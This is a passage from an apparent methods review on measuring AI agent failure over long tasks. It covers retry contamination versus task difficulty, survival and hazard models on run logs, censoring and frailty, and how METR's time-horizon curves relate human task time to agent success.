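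The size of the gain also depends on how hard the questions are. *LoHoSearch* (2026) combined Discard-All with a check of each answer before the agent submitted it. This added 14.0 points on BrowseComp but only 6.8 on LoHoSearch's harder questions. The paper calls the second gain marginal, although it raised the score from about 10% to 16.8%, an increase of two-thirds. When single attempts rarely succeed, a few more attempts can add only a few points.

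### Compared with parallel attempts

If Discard-All helps only by adding attempts, separate attempts should help as much for the same amount of work. Xia and colleagues made a similar comparison with seven ways of managing the context. All seven led agents to search more. In ordinary runs on BrowseComp, Qwen3.5 scored 35.0% with an average of 21.7 tool calls. Discarding old tool results raised the score to 44.6% with 40.8 calls, and handing work to sub-agents raised it to 54.0% with 57.4. The researchers therefore describe context management as a way of using more computation on each question.

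They then gave ordinary agents up to eight parallel attempts and agents with managed contexts up to four, and compared accuracy at equal numbers of tool calls. For both, they removed attempts in which the agent gave up or admitted uncertainty, then took the most common remaining answer. The best context-management method beat ordinary attempts on BrowseComp and on a version of it that searches a fixed collection of documents. On a third benchmark, xbench-DeepSearch, where agents gave up less often, ordinary attempts matched or beat that method.

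So extra tool calls alone probably don't explain the gains on the first two benchmarks. But the remaining advantage may not come from removing harmful text. Most of these methods carry facts forward through summaries, recent turns or reports from sub-agents, whereas each parallel attempt has to find everything again. Voting can also throw away a correct answer that only a minority of attempts found. Choosing the best of several methods after seeing the results also favours context management. Comparing Discard-All, which carries nothing forward, with parallel attempts of the same length would be a cleaner test.

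### Low success after a failed attempt

Agents often retry in the same conversation, with the failed attempt still visible. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, proposes that the old attempt contaminates the new one. In this model, the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and every later attempt with a lower probability, p₁. The chance of success within K attempts is

p₀ + (1 − p₀) × [1 − (1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹].

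Yang tests it on two figures from Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*. Verdent's coding agent fixed 76.1% of bugs on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt at every bug had an independent 76.1% chance of success, three attempts would fix 98.6% of bugs. Setting p₁ to 11.3% gives the observed 81.2%. Yang then assumes eight steps per attempt and concludes that contamination makes an error at each step about seven times as likely.

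The model fits with an error below 0.001, but one adjustable number can always fit one result. Verdent describes "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" but doesn't specify whether the failed attempts stayed in the context. It cites developers' habit of "iterative trials and rollbacks" as one reason for the measure, so each attempt may have started without the earlier ones in context.

Differences in difficulty explain the same figures without contamination. Suppose the agent can fix 81.2% of the bugs, each with a 93.7% chance per attempt, and can never fix the others:

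| Explanation | First attempt | Within two | Within three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 76.1% | 78.8% | 81.2% |
| Some bugs are too hard | 76.1% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

The bugs left after a failed attempt are mostly the impossible ones, so later attempts rarely succeed even with an empty context. Statisticians call this kind of selection frailty, and the next section returns to it. A two-attempt score could distinguish these two versions, but Verdent doesn't report one.

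Yang's other examples favour the second explanation. Two coding agents that started every attempt fresh also solved far fewer bugs than expected from independent attempts. USEagent fixed 33.2% of bugs with one attempt and 49.5% within five, while OpenHands rose from 26.8% to 44.1%. If attempts were independent, the expected five-attempt rates would be 86.7% for USEagent and 79.0% for OpenHands. These gaps of 37 and 35 points are about twice the one Yang attributes to contamination. Yang attributes them to task difficulty and treats that as a separate problem, but Verdent's bugs differ in difficulty too.

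Srinivasan and colleagues' data suggest how large the effect of difficulty could be. They measured how strongly outcomes cluster by task, on a scale where 0 means that attempts at one task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 means that they always end the same way. The four settings scored between 0.71 and 0.82. After one failure, the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds is

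average success rate × (1 − clustering).

With Verdent's average of 76.1%, a second attempt would succeed 14% to 22% of the time, and a third less often. Yang's 11.3% averages second and third attempts, so it leaves little for contamination to explain. This is only a rough check, because the clustering figures come from other agents and other bugs. These data don't show contamination, though the experiments on self-conditioning suggest it may well exist.

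Yang advises clearing the context before every retry. The model implies that this would raise Verdent's three-attempt score to 98.6%, but if some bugs are too hard for the agent, clearing the context would change the score very little.

### Holding the number of attempts fixed

To isolate the effect of context, every condition needs the same number of attempts. A researcher could collect tasks that an agent has failed once, restore the files, and give the agent a second attempt in three ways:

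| Second attempt | Files | Earlier text in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Restored | None |
| After its own failure | Restored | The failed attempt at this task |
| After unrelated work | Restored | A failed attempt of the same length at another task |

Each attempt gets the same budget, and the agent is told that its files are back in their original state. All three conditions use the same tasks and provide one extra try, so neither difficulty nor the retry advantage can explain a difference between them. If the fresh attempt beats the one after unrelated work, a long transcript hurts performance even when it is unrelated to the task. Comparing the two conditions without a fresh start shows whether reading its own failure hurts the agent more than reading someone else's, or whether knowing what went wrong helps.

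The experiment needs many failed first attempts. If fresh second attempts succeed 20% of the time and contaminated ones 11%, detecting the difference reliably takes about 250 second attempts in each condition. Verdent's agent failed to fix about 120 of 500 bugs on its first attempt, so each of those bugs would need several second attempts in each condition.

Xia and colleagues have tried something close to the middle row. When an agent gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer, they told it to keep searching, up to twice, with its old transcript in place. On BrowseComp, this lowered the share of GLM-4.7's runs that ended in one of those ways only from 58.2% to 57.8%. Testing whether the old transcript limited the improvement would require a second search of the same length on the same questions, with the transcript cleared.

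## Measuring failure step by step in run logs

The methods so far require new runs, but anyone who uses agents already has logs of old ones. These logs usually include every action, the context length when the agent chose it, and the final result. With enough logs, a researcher can estimate how the risk of failure changes from step to step and whether it is higher when the context is long. The weakness of logs is that each context grew out of what the agent did instead of being assigned by a researcher.

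### Comparing runs with similar contexts

The simplest analysis sorts runs into groups. In *ProgramDistill*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a web application with some features removed, along with a working copy whose code they couldn't see. The agents had to use the copy to find out how the missing features behaved, then rebuild them. The features form chains. For example, a user has to create a board before editing a card on it. Restoration depth is the number of features in a chain that the agent has to rebuild. A run succeeds only if a recorded series of user actions works from start to finish.

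Nine models attempted 300 tasks. Between depth 1 and depth 8, the typical prompt at each step grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens, and success fell from 83.4% to 23.1%. The researchers then grouped the runs by their average prompt length:

| Average prompt per step | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 80,000 tokens | 82.6% | 77.1% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 24.2% |
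| 80,000 to 120,000 | 77.0% | 58.9% | 39.5% | 30.1% | 22.5% |
| 120,000 to 200,000 | 54.5% | 68.8% | 33.3% | 25.4% | 23.1% |

Success fell with depth in all three groups, so longer prompts probably don't explain most of the decline. Most of the growth in prompt length also happened by depth 4, and success kept falling after that. But this isn't a controlled comparison, because prompt length partly depends on how a run goes. A depth-1 run that averaged more than 120,000 tokens was unusually long for such a small repair and had probably run into problems, which may be why only 54.5% of those runs succeeded.

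A second check compared runs on the same task. For each run, the researchers subtracted the task's average prompt length from the run's own, did the same for success, and correlated the two differences. The correlation was +0.11, so on a given task the runs with longer prompts succeeded slightly more often. The earlier correlation, among all runs at the same depth, was between −0.20 and −0.05. The change is probably due to differences between tasks, since harder tasks would produce both longer prompts and more failures at the same depth.

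The small positive correlation could come from differences between models, so it doesn't show that long prompts help. The runs on each task came from nine models, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, also spent by far the most steps looking at the two applications (191 per run, compared with 46 for Gemini 3.1 Pro). Mehtiyev and Assunção had the same problem when they compared different agents on one task. Subtracting each model's average as well would help correct for these differences.

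Error compounding could explain much of the decline with depth. An agent that restores each feature 83.4% of the time would restore all eight 23.4% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. The match is partly luck, because these rates average over strong and weak models. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 96% of single-feature (depth-1) tasks, which predicts 72% at depth 8, but it achieved 32%. Even that gap is uncertain because there were only 50 depth-1 tasks. Opus's true success rate on them could be as low as 86%, which would predict 31% at depth 8.

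The deeper tasks also had more code to restore per feature, with the code growing 9.3 times for eight times as many features. Agents looked at the working copy about 8 times per feature at depth 8, down from 35 at depth 1, so some of the loss may come from less checking of each feature.

Grouping tasks by the number of turns is less informative. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) splits 108 tasks involving ordinary software, such as email and online shops, into three equal groups by the average number of turns they took across all models. Success was generally lower in the groups with more turns, but it barely differed between the middle and highest-turn groups, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 did better in the highest-turn group.

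The groups are named Easy, Medium and Hard, as if the number of turns a run took measured the task's difficulty. But a hard task that models abandon early has few turns, so it can end up in the Easy group. The researchers suspect that models often stopped too soon. Agents also differ in whether their failed runs are longer or shorter than their successful ones. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, a 2025 comparison of three coding agents, successful runs of OpenHands used more input tokens than failed ones, while RepairAgent used more tokens when it failed.

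### One row for every step

A hazard model uses more of the log, because it takes account of when each run failed. The first job is to turn the logs into a table with one row for every step that a run began without having failed:

| Run | Step | Context before the step, in tokens | Task difficulty | Failed at this step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8,000 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 9,000 | 0.2 | 0 |
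| A | 3 | 14,000 | 0.2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 8,000 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 8,500 | 0.6 | 0 |

Run A failed at its third step, so it has no rows after that. Run B stopped after two steps without failing. A task's difficulty here is the share of other agents' runs that failed it, because calculating difficulty from the runs under study would leak their results into the prediction.

A logistic regression then estimates the hazard in each row:

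log(h ÷ (1 − h)) = αₜ + β × Cₜ + γ × D,

where h is the hazard at step t, αₜ is a baseline for that step number, Cₜ is the context before the step in tens of thousands of tokens, and D is the task's difficulty. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of failing. If β is 0.2, every extra 10,000 tokens multiplies those odds by e⁰·², or 1.22. A run with a 2% hazard would then have a hazard of about 5.3% if its context were 50,000 tokens longer. With hundreds of steps, a smooth curve or one baseline for every ten steps can replace the separate αₜ.

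Late steps have few rows because only runs that have survived that far still count. Peng and colleagues warn of the same problem when estimating success at the later stages of a full run. Rows from the same run are also related, as are runs on the same task. A regression that treats every row as a separate observation will produce intervals that are too narrow, so the researcher should calculate them by resampling whole tasks.

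The formula assumes that extra text has the same effect at step 5 as at step 100, but that assumption can fail. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) fitted several survival models to 36,951 turns of adversarial conversations with nine language models, treating an inconsistent answer as the event. Some of the most important predictors violated the proportional hazards assumption, under which a factor multiplies the risk by the same amount throughout. Adding a Cₜ × t term to the regression lets the effect of context change as the run goes on.

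### Runs that end without failing

Many runs stop before anyone can tell whether they would have failed. Statisticians call these runs censored. The table has a row marked 0 for each step a censored run took, and no rows after it stops. Deleting censored runs would remove their safe steps and make the hazard look too high. Counting them as failures at their last step would create a false jump in risk at the step limit.

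Censoring is only safe if the reason for stopping is unrelated to the risk of failure. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes logs in which this is often not the case. The benchmark has 20 large software projects, such as rewriting Kubernetes in another programming language, with time limits of two to ten hours. Of the 746 failed runs the researchers examined, 141 have no steps to put in the table because the software crashed before the agent did anything. Another 79 had unclear causes. Of the remaining 526 runs, 165 ran out of time and 40 ended because the agent stopped too early.

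An agent that gives up is probably in trouble already, so it is too generous to treat its run as censored, which assumes it would have faced the same risk as the runs that carried on. Timeouts are harder to classify because their status depends on what is being measured. If the event is the agent's first serious error, a run that reaches the time limit without one is censored. If the question is whether the agent finishes in time, reaching the limit is a failure. Timeouts were not random either, since 63 of the 83 examined in an audit came from Terminus 2, the framework whose agents most often repeated earlier tool calls.

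Success also ends a run, and treating it as censoring causes a different mistake. Suppose that at every step 2% of the remaining runs fail and 3% finish successfully. After 50 steps, 37% have failed. A survival curve that treats successful runs as censored gives 64%, because it estimates how many would have failed if none could succeed. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) recommends a separate hazard for each way a run can end, censoring only runs that reach the budget. The Aalen–Johansen estimator gives the share of runs that have failed by a given step. It multiplies the share of runs still going at the start of each step by that step's failure hazard, then adds up the results.

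### A survival study of early claims

The largest published example with agents is *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026). It adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, the agent either waited or claimed its single reward, which ended the run. The event modeled is the first claim, which is unusual because an agent that claims early has given up a larger reward but hasn't failed at a piece of work.

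The researchers ran eight models through 84,540 runs. They varied the character each agent played, whether it could see what other agents had done, and whether it had to question itself before deciding. About one run in six ended in an early claim, and the rest were censored at step 20. The regression has the form above, with a baseline for each step, but its predictors are the experimental conditions and the model instead of context and difficulty.

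Playing a child multiplied the odds of claiming at a given step by 8.65 compared with playing an adult, and playing a senior multiplied them by 5.60. Requiring self-questioning raised the odds by 10%. Seeing the other agents' choices made no clear difference. Because the researchers assigned these conditions, the estimates are better evidence of cause than estimates from the same regression on ordinary logs would be.

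The timing is harder to interpret. About 6% of runs ended at the first step, and the risk was low afterwards. Some models had a nearly constant risk, some had only the early peak, and for two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral Small, the risk of a claim rose again near the end. One of the study's graphs labels a group of models "Context Fatigue", but the regression has no measure of context. The late claims could have come from the text growing with every step, the rising step number that each agent could see, or the approaching end of the task.

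The early peak could also come from mixing very different runs. Of the 13,780 claims the researchers sorted by stated reason, 4,545 came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 15 from GPT-4o mini. Once the runs most likely to produce a claim have ended, the agent would have waited anyway in most of those left, so the average risk falls.

### A falling average when no run gets safer

The same thing happens when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a log has 1,000 runs, each on a different task. On half of the tasks the agent has a 1% chance of failing at every step, and on the other half a 10% chance. Neither chance ever changes. The hazard for all runs together is

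(0.01 × 0.99ᵗ⁻¹ + 0.10 × 0.90ᵗ⁻¹) ÷ (0.99ᵗ⁻¹ + 0.90ᵗ⁻¹),

where the powers are the shares of easy and hard runs that have survived to step t.

| Step | Runs left on easy tasks | Runs left on hard tasks | Hazard for all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 5.5% |
| 11 | 452 | 174 | 3.5% |
| 21 | 409 | 61 | 2.2% |
| 51 | 303 | 3 | 1.1% |

By step 51, the average risk of failure has fallen to a fifth of its starting value, even though no individual run has become safer. The average fell because nearly all the hard runs have failed, leaving the easy ones. This is another case of frailty, here an unobserved difference in difficulty between tasks that multiplies the hazard of every run on a given task.

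Frailty can hide real degradation. If a long history doubled every run's risk from step 21 onwards, the hazard at that step would be 4.3%, still lower than at step 1. A researcher looking at the average would conclude that agents get safer as they work. Frailty also distorts the estimated effect of context. Rows with long contexts come mostly from late steps, and so mostly from easy tasks. Unless the regression accounts for difficulty, long contexts will look harmless or even helpful.

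The usual remedy is to run each task several times and give each task its own term:

log(h ÷ (1 − h)) = αₜ + β × Cₜ + uᵢ,

where uᵢ is higher for harder tasks. The regression then compares the early and late steps of runs on the same task. With one run per task and no good measure of difficulty, the log can't distinguish a falling risk from frailty. A later section explains how this affects curves that relate success to task length.

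Even a task term doesn't account for differences between runs of the same task. Two runs on the same bug may have different risks of failure from step 3 onwards because one settled on a bad plan. Runs with bad plans tend to fail first, so the average hazard among the remaining runs of that task also falls.

### Long contexts as a symptom

A bad plan also tends to lengthen the context. Suppose that at step 20, runs that misread a bug have 60,000 tokens of context and an 8% hazard, while the others have 30,000 tokens and a 2% hazard. The regression would attribute a roughly fourfold increase in the odds of failure to the 30,000 extra tokens, even if the extra text had no effect and clearing it would not help.

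This probably affects the figures on summaries in *SWE-Marathon*. With Terminus 2, none of the 71 scored runs in which the software summarised older text succeeded, compared with 8.9% of runs without a summary. If the summarised runs had each had an 8.9% chance of success, all 71 would fail by luck only about once in 750 times. But software usually summarises because the context is nearly full, so these runs were already long, and many may have been going badly. Some models also had context limits of about 200,000 tokens, while others had a million. Models with smaller limits would need summaries sooner, and if they were also weaker, the gap in success rates would partly reflect differences between the models.

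Desai and colleagues cautiously interpret the result as a sign that summaries are associated with failure and don't save failing runs. A fairer test of summarising would take runs by one model on one task and, when the context fills up, summarise it in only half of them.

Comparing total token use within each task has a similar flaw. Across the benchmark, the fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens for their task succeeded 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most succeeded 8.3% of the time. But the runs on each task came from 13 combinations of model and framework, and token use depends heavily on the framework, so ranking runs by token use partly sorts them by framework. For example, GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.40 million tokens per run in Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in Codex.

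Total tokens are also a poor measure of context length, because about 99.5% of them were input, much of it read repeatedly. A hundred calls with a context of 50,000 tokens use as many input tokens as ten calls with 500,000. The total also includes tokens used after the decisive mistake. On one task, converting a robot-control program, failed runs used a median of 9.0 million tokens and successful runs 2.2 million. On another, the medians were 19.5 million for failed runs and 18.5 million for successful ones. Some of the extra tokens on the first task may come from failed runs continuing after the mistake.

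The regression above uses the context just before each step, which excludes text that came after the failure but still includes text the agent produced while struggling earlier. Adding the number of failed commands so far to the regression would help account for that earlier struggle. But if a long context causes some of those failed commands, holding their number fixed hides part of the harm that the researcher wants to measure.

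Desai and colleagues also found that in long runs, agents often make the same tool call many times in a row, 877 times in one case. With Claude Code, 41.9% of the runs with the least repetition succeeded, compared with 3.2% of those with the most. They take this as evidence that behaviour degrades in long contexts. But an agent that is stuck might repeat itself in a short context too. A better test would compare short and long contexts at the same step of the same task, to see whether repetition is more likely to start when the context is long.

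### Choosing the moment of failure

A hazard model needs the step at which each failure happened, and that step may be hard to identify. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message. The agent built the whole site in the wrong folder, and the first visible error came at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository.

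The study covers 1,184 failed runs and 610 successful ones on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. For each failed run, annotators recorded the step where the decisive error occurred, the step after which the agent never recovered, and the step where trouble first became visible. The median was step 7 for the decisive error, about step 12 for the point of no recovery, and about step 16 for the first visible sign, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. Dating failures by the first visible sign would make long contexts look more harmful than they were, because the context had grown since the decisive error.

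The early median doesn't show that early steps are riskier, since most failures would come early even if the hazard were constant. Estimating the hazard would also require counting the runs still at risk at each step, including those that later succeeded.

Using the first error of any kind would err in the opposite direction, since agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs. Using the decisive error avoids this, but annotators can identify it only after seeing how the run ended. If an agent makes the same mistake in two runs and repairs it in one, only the other run has an event. A mistake just before the step limit leaves little time for repair, so it is more likely to count as decisive. The hazard could then rise towards the end of runs even if the agent makes mistakes at a constant rate.

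A better approach is to estimate two hazards: the chance at each step that a run with no errors so far makes one, and the chance that a run with an error recovers. A long context could affect either one. When runs do recover, they seem to recover quickly. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts lasted a median of 12. Failed attempts continue until the run ends, so their length depends partly on the step limit.

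Zhao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 draft labels for more than 63,000 steps, and two people then checked every failed run. The annotators agreed well, scoring between 0.78 and 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Both had seen the same draft, though, so their agreement may overstate the accuracy of the dates.

Fully automatic labels are much less reliable. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the best method tested found the step that caused the failure in 50.0% of cases. Random errors in the labelled step would blur the hazard curve, but these errors may be biased towards later steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that later steps can look more wrong because they inherit an earlier mistake. If every label came ten steps late, an agent with a constant hazard would appear to face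 no risk for the first ten steps and then a sudden jump in risk.

Some runs have no single step where the failure occurred. An agent may abandon one approach and try another, and *DoVer* (2025) notes that each attempt can contain its own decisive error. In that case, it makes more sense to start a new series of rows for each attempt and record which attempt the rows belong to.

### Separating steps from tokens

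Step number and context length usually rise together. If every step adds exactly 800 tokens, every run has 40,000 more tokens at step 51 than at step 1, and a regression cannot separate the effect of step number on failure risk from the effect of context length. In real runs, the number of tokens added per step varies, so a regression can produce separate estimates. But those estimates depend on the runs whose contexts are unusually long or short for their step, and those runs may be unusual in other ways. For instance, an agent may have opened a huge file because its task was complicated.

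Capping the context length separates it from the number of steps, because the agent keeps taking steps after the context stops growing. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is an early example that tested models since replaced by newer ones. Its agents ran a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock and setting prices for up to 2,000 messages. The model saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. Each model had five runs, and on average across those runs, every model eventually stopped selling.

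| Model | Average day the context filled up | Average day sales stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |

Across all nine models, the correlation between the two days was only 0.167. Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input length can't alone explain the decline. Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its context had stopped growing, which supports their conclusion but doesn't show that context length was harmless. If a full context carried a constant 2% risk of collapse per day, the average collapse would come 50 days after the context filled up, which is close to Sonnet's 51.

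With nine models, the correlation is also very imprecise, and its true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Some of the dates may be censored too. The same column of the results lists 67 days for the human who tried the task, but that was when the human's test ended. If a model was still selling at its last message, its last day would also mark only the end of the run, and averaging it with real collapses would make collapse seem to come too early.

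Changing the limit on how much history the agent keeps gives more direct evidence about length. GPT-4o mini did worse with 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history than with 10,000, but this is uncertain because there were only five runs per setting and results varied widely between runs. Changing the limit also changes how much the agent can remember, so the result is the net effect of length and memory, as it is with a context reset.

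The same idea can turn ordinary logging into an experiment. When a run reaches step 40, software that already shortens old tool outputs could choose at random whether to shorten them or leave them alone. The regression would use only the rows from step 40 onwards, with the random choice in place of context length. On average, hard tasks and earlier struggle would be equally common in both groups. Reliably detecting a hazard that is 50% higher in one group would take about 190 failures in total, whether the runs last 20 more steps or 200.

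## What a time-horizon curve measures

The best-known graphs of how AI agents perform on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They use how long each task takes a person and whether the agent completed it, but not when each run failed, which run logs can show. An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured in human completion time, at which its predicted success rate is a stated level, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the agent can do, not how long it can keep working.

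### From human times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The original 170 included 66 single-step questions that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks of one minute to about 30 hours, and seven machine-learning projects of about eight hours.
2. Pay skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and take the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If two people take one hour and four hours, the length is two hours.
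3. Run the agent on every task, typically eight times, and mark each run as a pass or a fail.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the logarithm of the task's length.
5. Find the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve is a logistic one:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),

where t is the task's length in human time, h the 50% horizon and β the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. For the models Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

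METR's time-horizon plot shows each model's horizon against its release date. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Each point on the plot summarises one success curve, which shows a model's success rate against the time humans take to complete each task.

These are some of the published figures:

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | About 50 minutes |
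| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week |

Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task suite had few very long tasks, and that the human completion times for those tasks were more often guesses. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

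The latest update is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which METR published on 20 November. The work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra is rounded and second-hand. It comes from The Information's coverage, which Faisal (2026) relays in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, along with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one judgement task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful.

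### Human time is not the agent's time

In the FAQ for *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR calls the horizon "a measure of the difficulty of a task" and distinguishes it from the time an AI spends. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. A task that takes a person two hours may therefore be a fairly short run for an agent.

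Human time isn't a count of tokens either. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, compared the two on 50 problems that require both mathematics and programming. They divided all the tokens a model generated on a problem by its number of correct answers, then fitted

tokens per correct answer = a × (human time)ᵇ.

The exponent b was below 1 for 20 of 25 model configurations. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.64, so a problem that took people ten times as long needed only about 4.4 times as many tokens. The fits exclude problems that a model failed more than half the time, so they may not hold near the limit of that model's ability. The human times are also rough, because the site starts timing when it publishes a problem, not when someone begins work.

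A task's human time depends on who does it. On a small set of METR's own code changes, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Timing maintainers instead would move those tasks far to the left on the graph, although the agent's steps, tokens and context would stay the same.

The tasks also differ in kind. In the original suite, a three-second task asks which of four files is a shell script. A one-minute task is to look up a fact on Wikipedia, and a 56-minute task is to work out conversion rules from example files. One eight-hour task requires writing custom code for a graphics processor to make a program 30 times faster. An agent that fails the eight-hour task may not know how to write that code. A falling success curve therefore can't show that an agent performs worse the longer it works or that its context decays.

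METR excludes the kind of task that would test length most directly. It treats solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and it doesn't consider searching a ten-million-word text a long task, because many people could share the work. Under this rule, most of the tests described earlier that add work or text at fixed difficulty would not count as long tasks.

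In repeated runs of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task in each run, eight runs would all end the same way on fewer than one task in 100. Failure near the horizon therefore depends heavily on the task, which suggests differences in difficulty more than accidents during a run. However, a context effect that reliably caused failure on certain tasks would produce the same pattern.

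### Two accounts of the same curve

Toby Ord, a philosopher, attributes the falling curve to errors compounding across many subtasks of similar difficulty. In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Jacob Hilton instead argues that a longer task is more likely to contain one very hard subtask, and he approximates the difficulty of the whole task by that of its hardest part. A Bradley–Terry score is a rating used to predict who will win a contest, like a chess rating. Here the contest is between the agent and the task, and the task's duration serves as its rating.

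Hilton's model works like a lottery. The task draws n_T random numbers between 0 and 1, one for the difficulty of each subtask, and the agent draws n_M numbers for its ability. The agent succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. Each of the n_M + n_T numbers is equally likely to be the highest overall, so

P(success) = n_M ÷ (n_M + n_T).

If n_T is proportional to the task's human time, this is METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1.

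The two accounts give similar predictions around the horizon. They differ more on very long tasks, and most of all on long tasks made of easy parts. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, they predict these success rates:

| Task | All parts must succeed | Hardest part decides |
|---|---|---|
| Typical 15-minute task | 84% | 80% |
| Typical one-hour task | 50% | 50% |
| Typical four-hour task | 6% | 20% |
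| Typical eight-hour task | 0.4% | 11% |
| Eight hours of easy one-minute parts | 62% | Nearly 100% |

The last row assumes that the agent gets each of the 480 easy parts right 99.9% of the time, and 0.999⁴⁸⁰ is 62%. In Hilton's model, if no easy part has a difficulty above 0.5, an agent that draws 60 numbers will almost certainly succeed whether there are ten parts or 480, because at least one of its numbers will almost certainly be above 0.5. On jobs with many easy parts, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados's results favour Ord's account, since models that could handle single items mostly failed on 2,000 at once. But those jobs aren't long tasks in METR's sense.

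Hilton tested the predicted slope on METR's original data. For 14 models, the slope was between 0.71 and 1.13, and usually a little below 1. Hilton says errors in the human times would produce this small shortfall. Newer models fit the prediction less well. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in March 2026. Together with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, that implies a slope of about 0.6.

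Similar slopes across models don't favour either account, because in both the success rate depends only on the ratio of task length to the agent's horizon. Every model's curve should therefore have the same shape on a logarithmic axis.

Hilton accepts that neither account is complete. Ord's leaves out that agents can recover from small errors, and Hilton's leaves out that they can fail on a part that isn't the hardest. In reply, Ord suggests a model in which the agent must pass every subtask in a series, with the chance of success varying between subtasks. He calls the constant-risk version a null hypothesis for others to improve on.

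Neither account needs the agent to get worse during a run. Ord's assumes constant reliability, and Hilton's has no order of events at all.

### Where human time stops predicting difficulty

A time horizon is only meaningful if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian tested this with 228 METR tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

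If risk simply built up with the time a task takes a human, success rates in that region should fall steeply. An agent that succeeds on 90% of two-minute tasks would succeed on 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, of 30-minute tasks under Ord's account, and on 38% under Hilton's. The region may be flat only because of the tasks METR chose. Even so, raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

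Nguyen and Fithian also gave each model an ability score that was not converted to hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's figures may therefore mainly be a general ability score expressed in hours.

The method fails more clearly on video. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied it to other benchmarks, including Video-MME, which consists of questions about videos of different lengths. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for those of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall to 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. But a person can skip to the relevant scene, so answering a question about a 17-hour video doesn't take 17 hours.

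METR didn't report a horizon for video. It left out any benchmark where, for more than half of the models, doubling the length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. That multiplier averaged about 1.8 on its software tasks, while the Gemini figures imply roughly 1.15.

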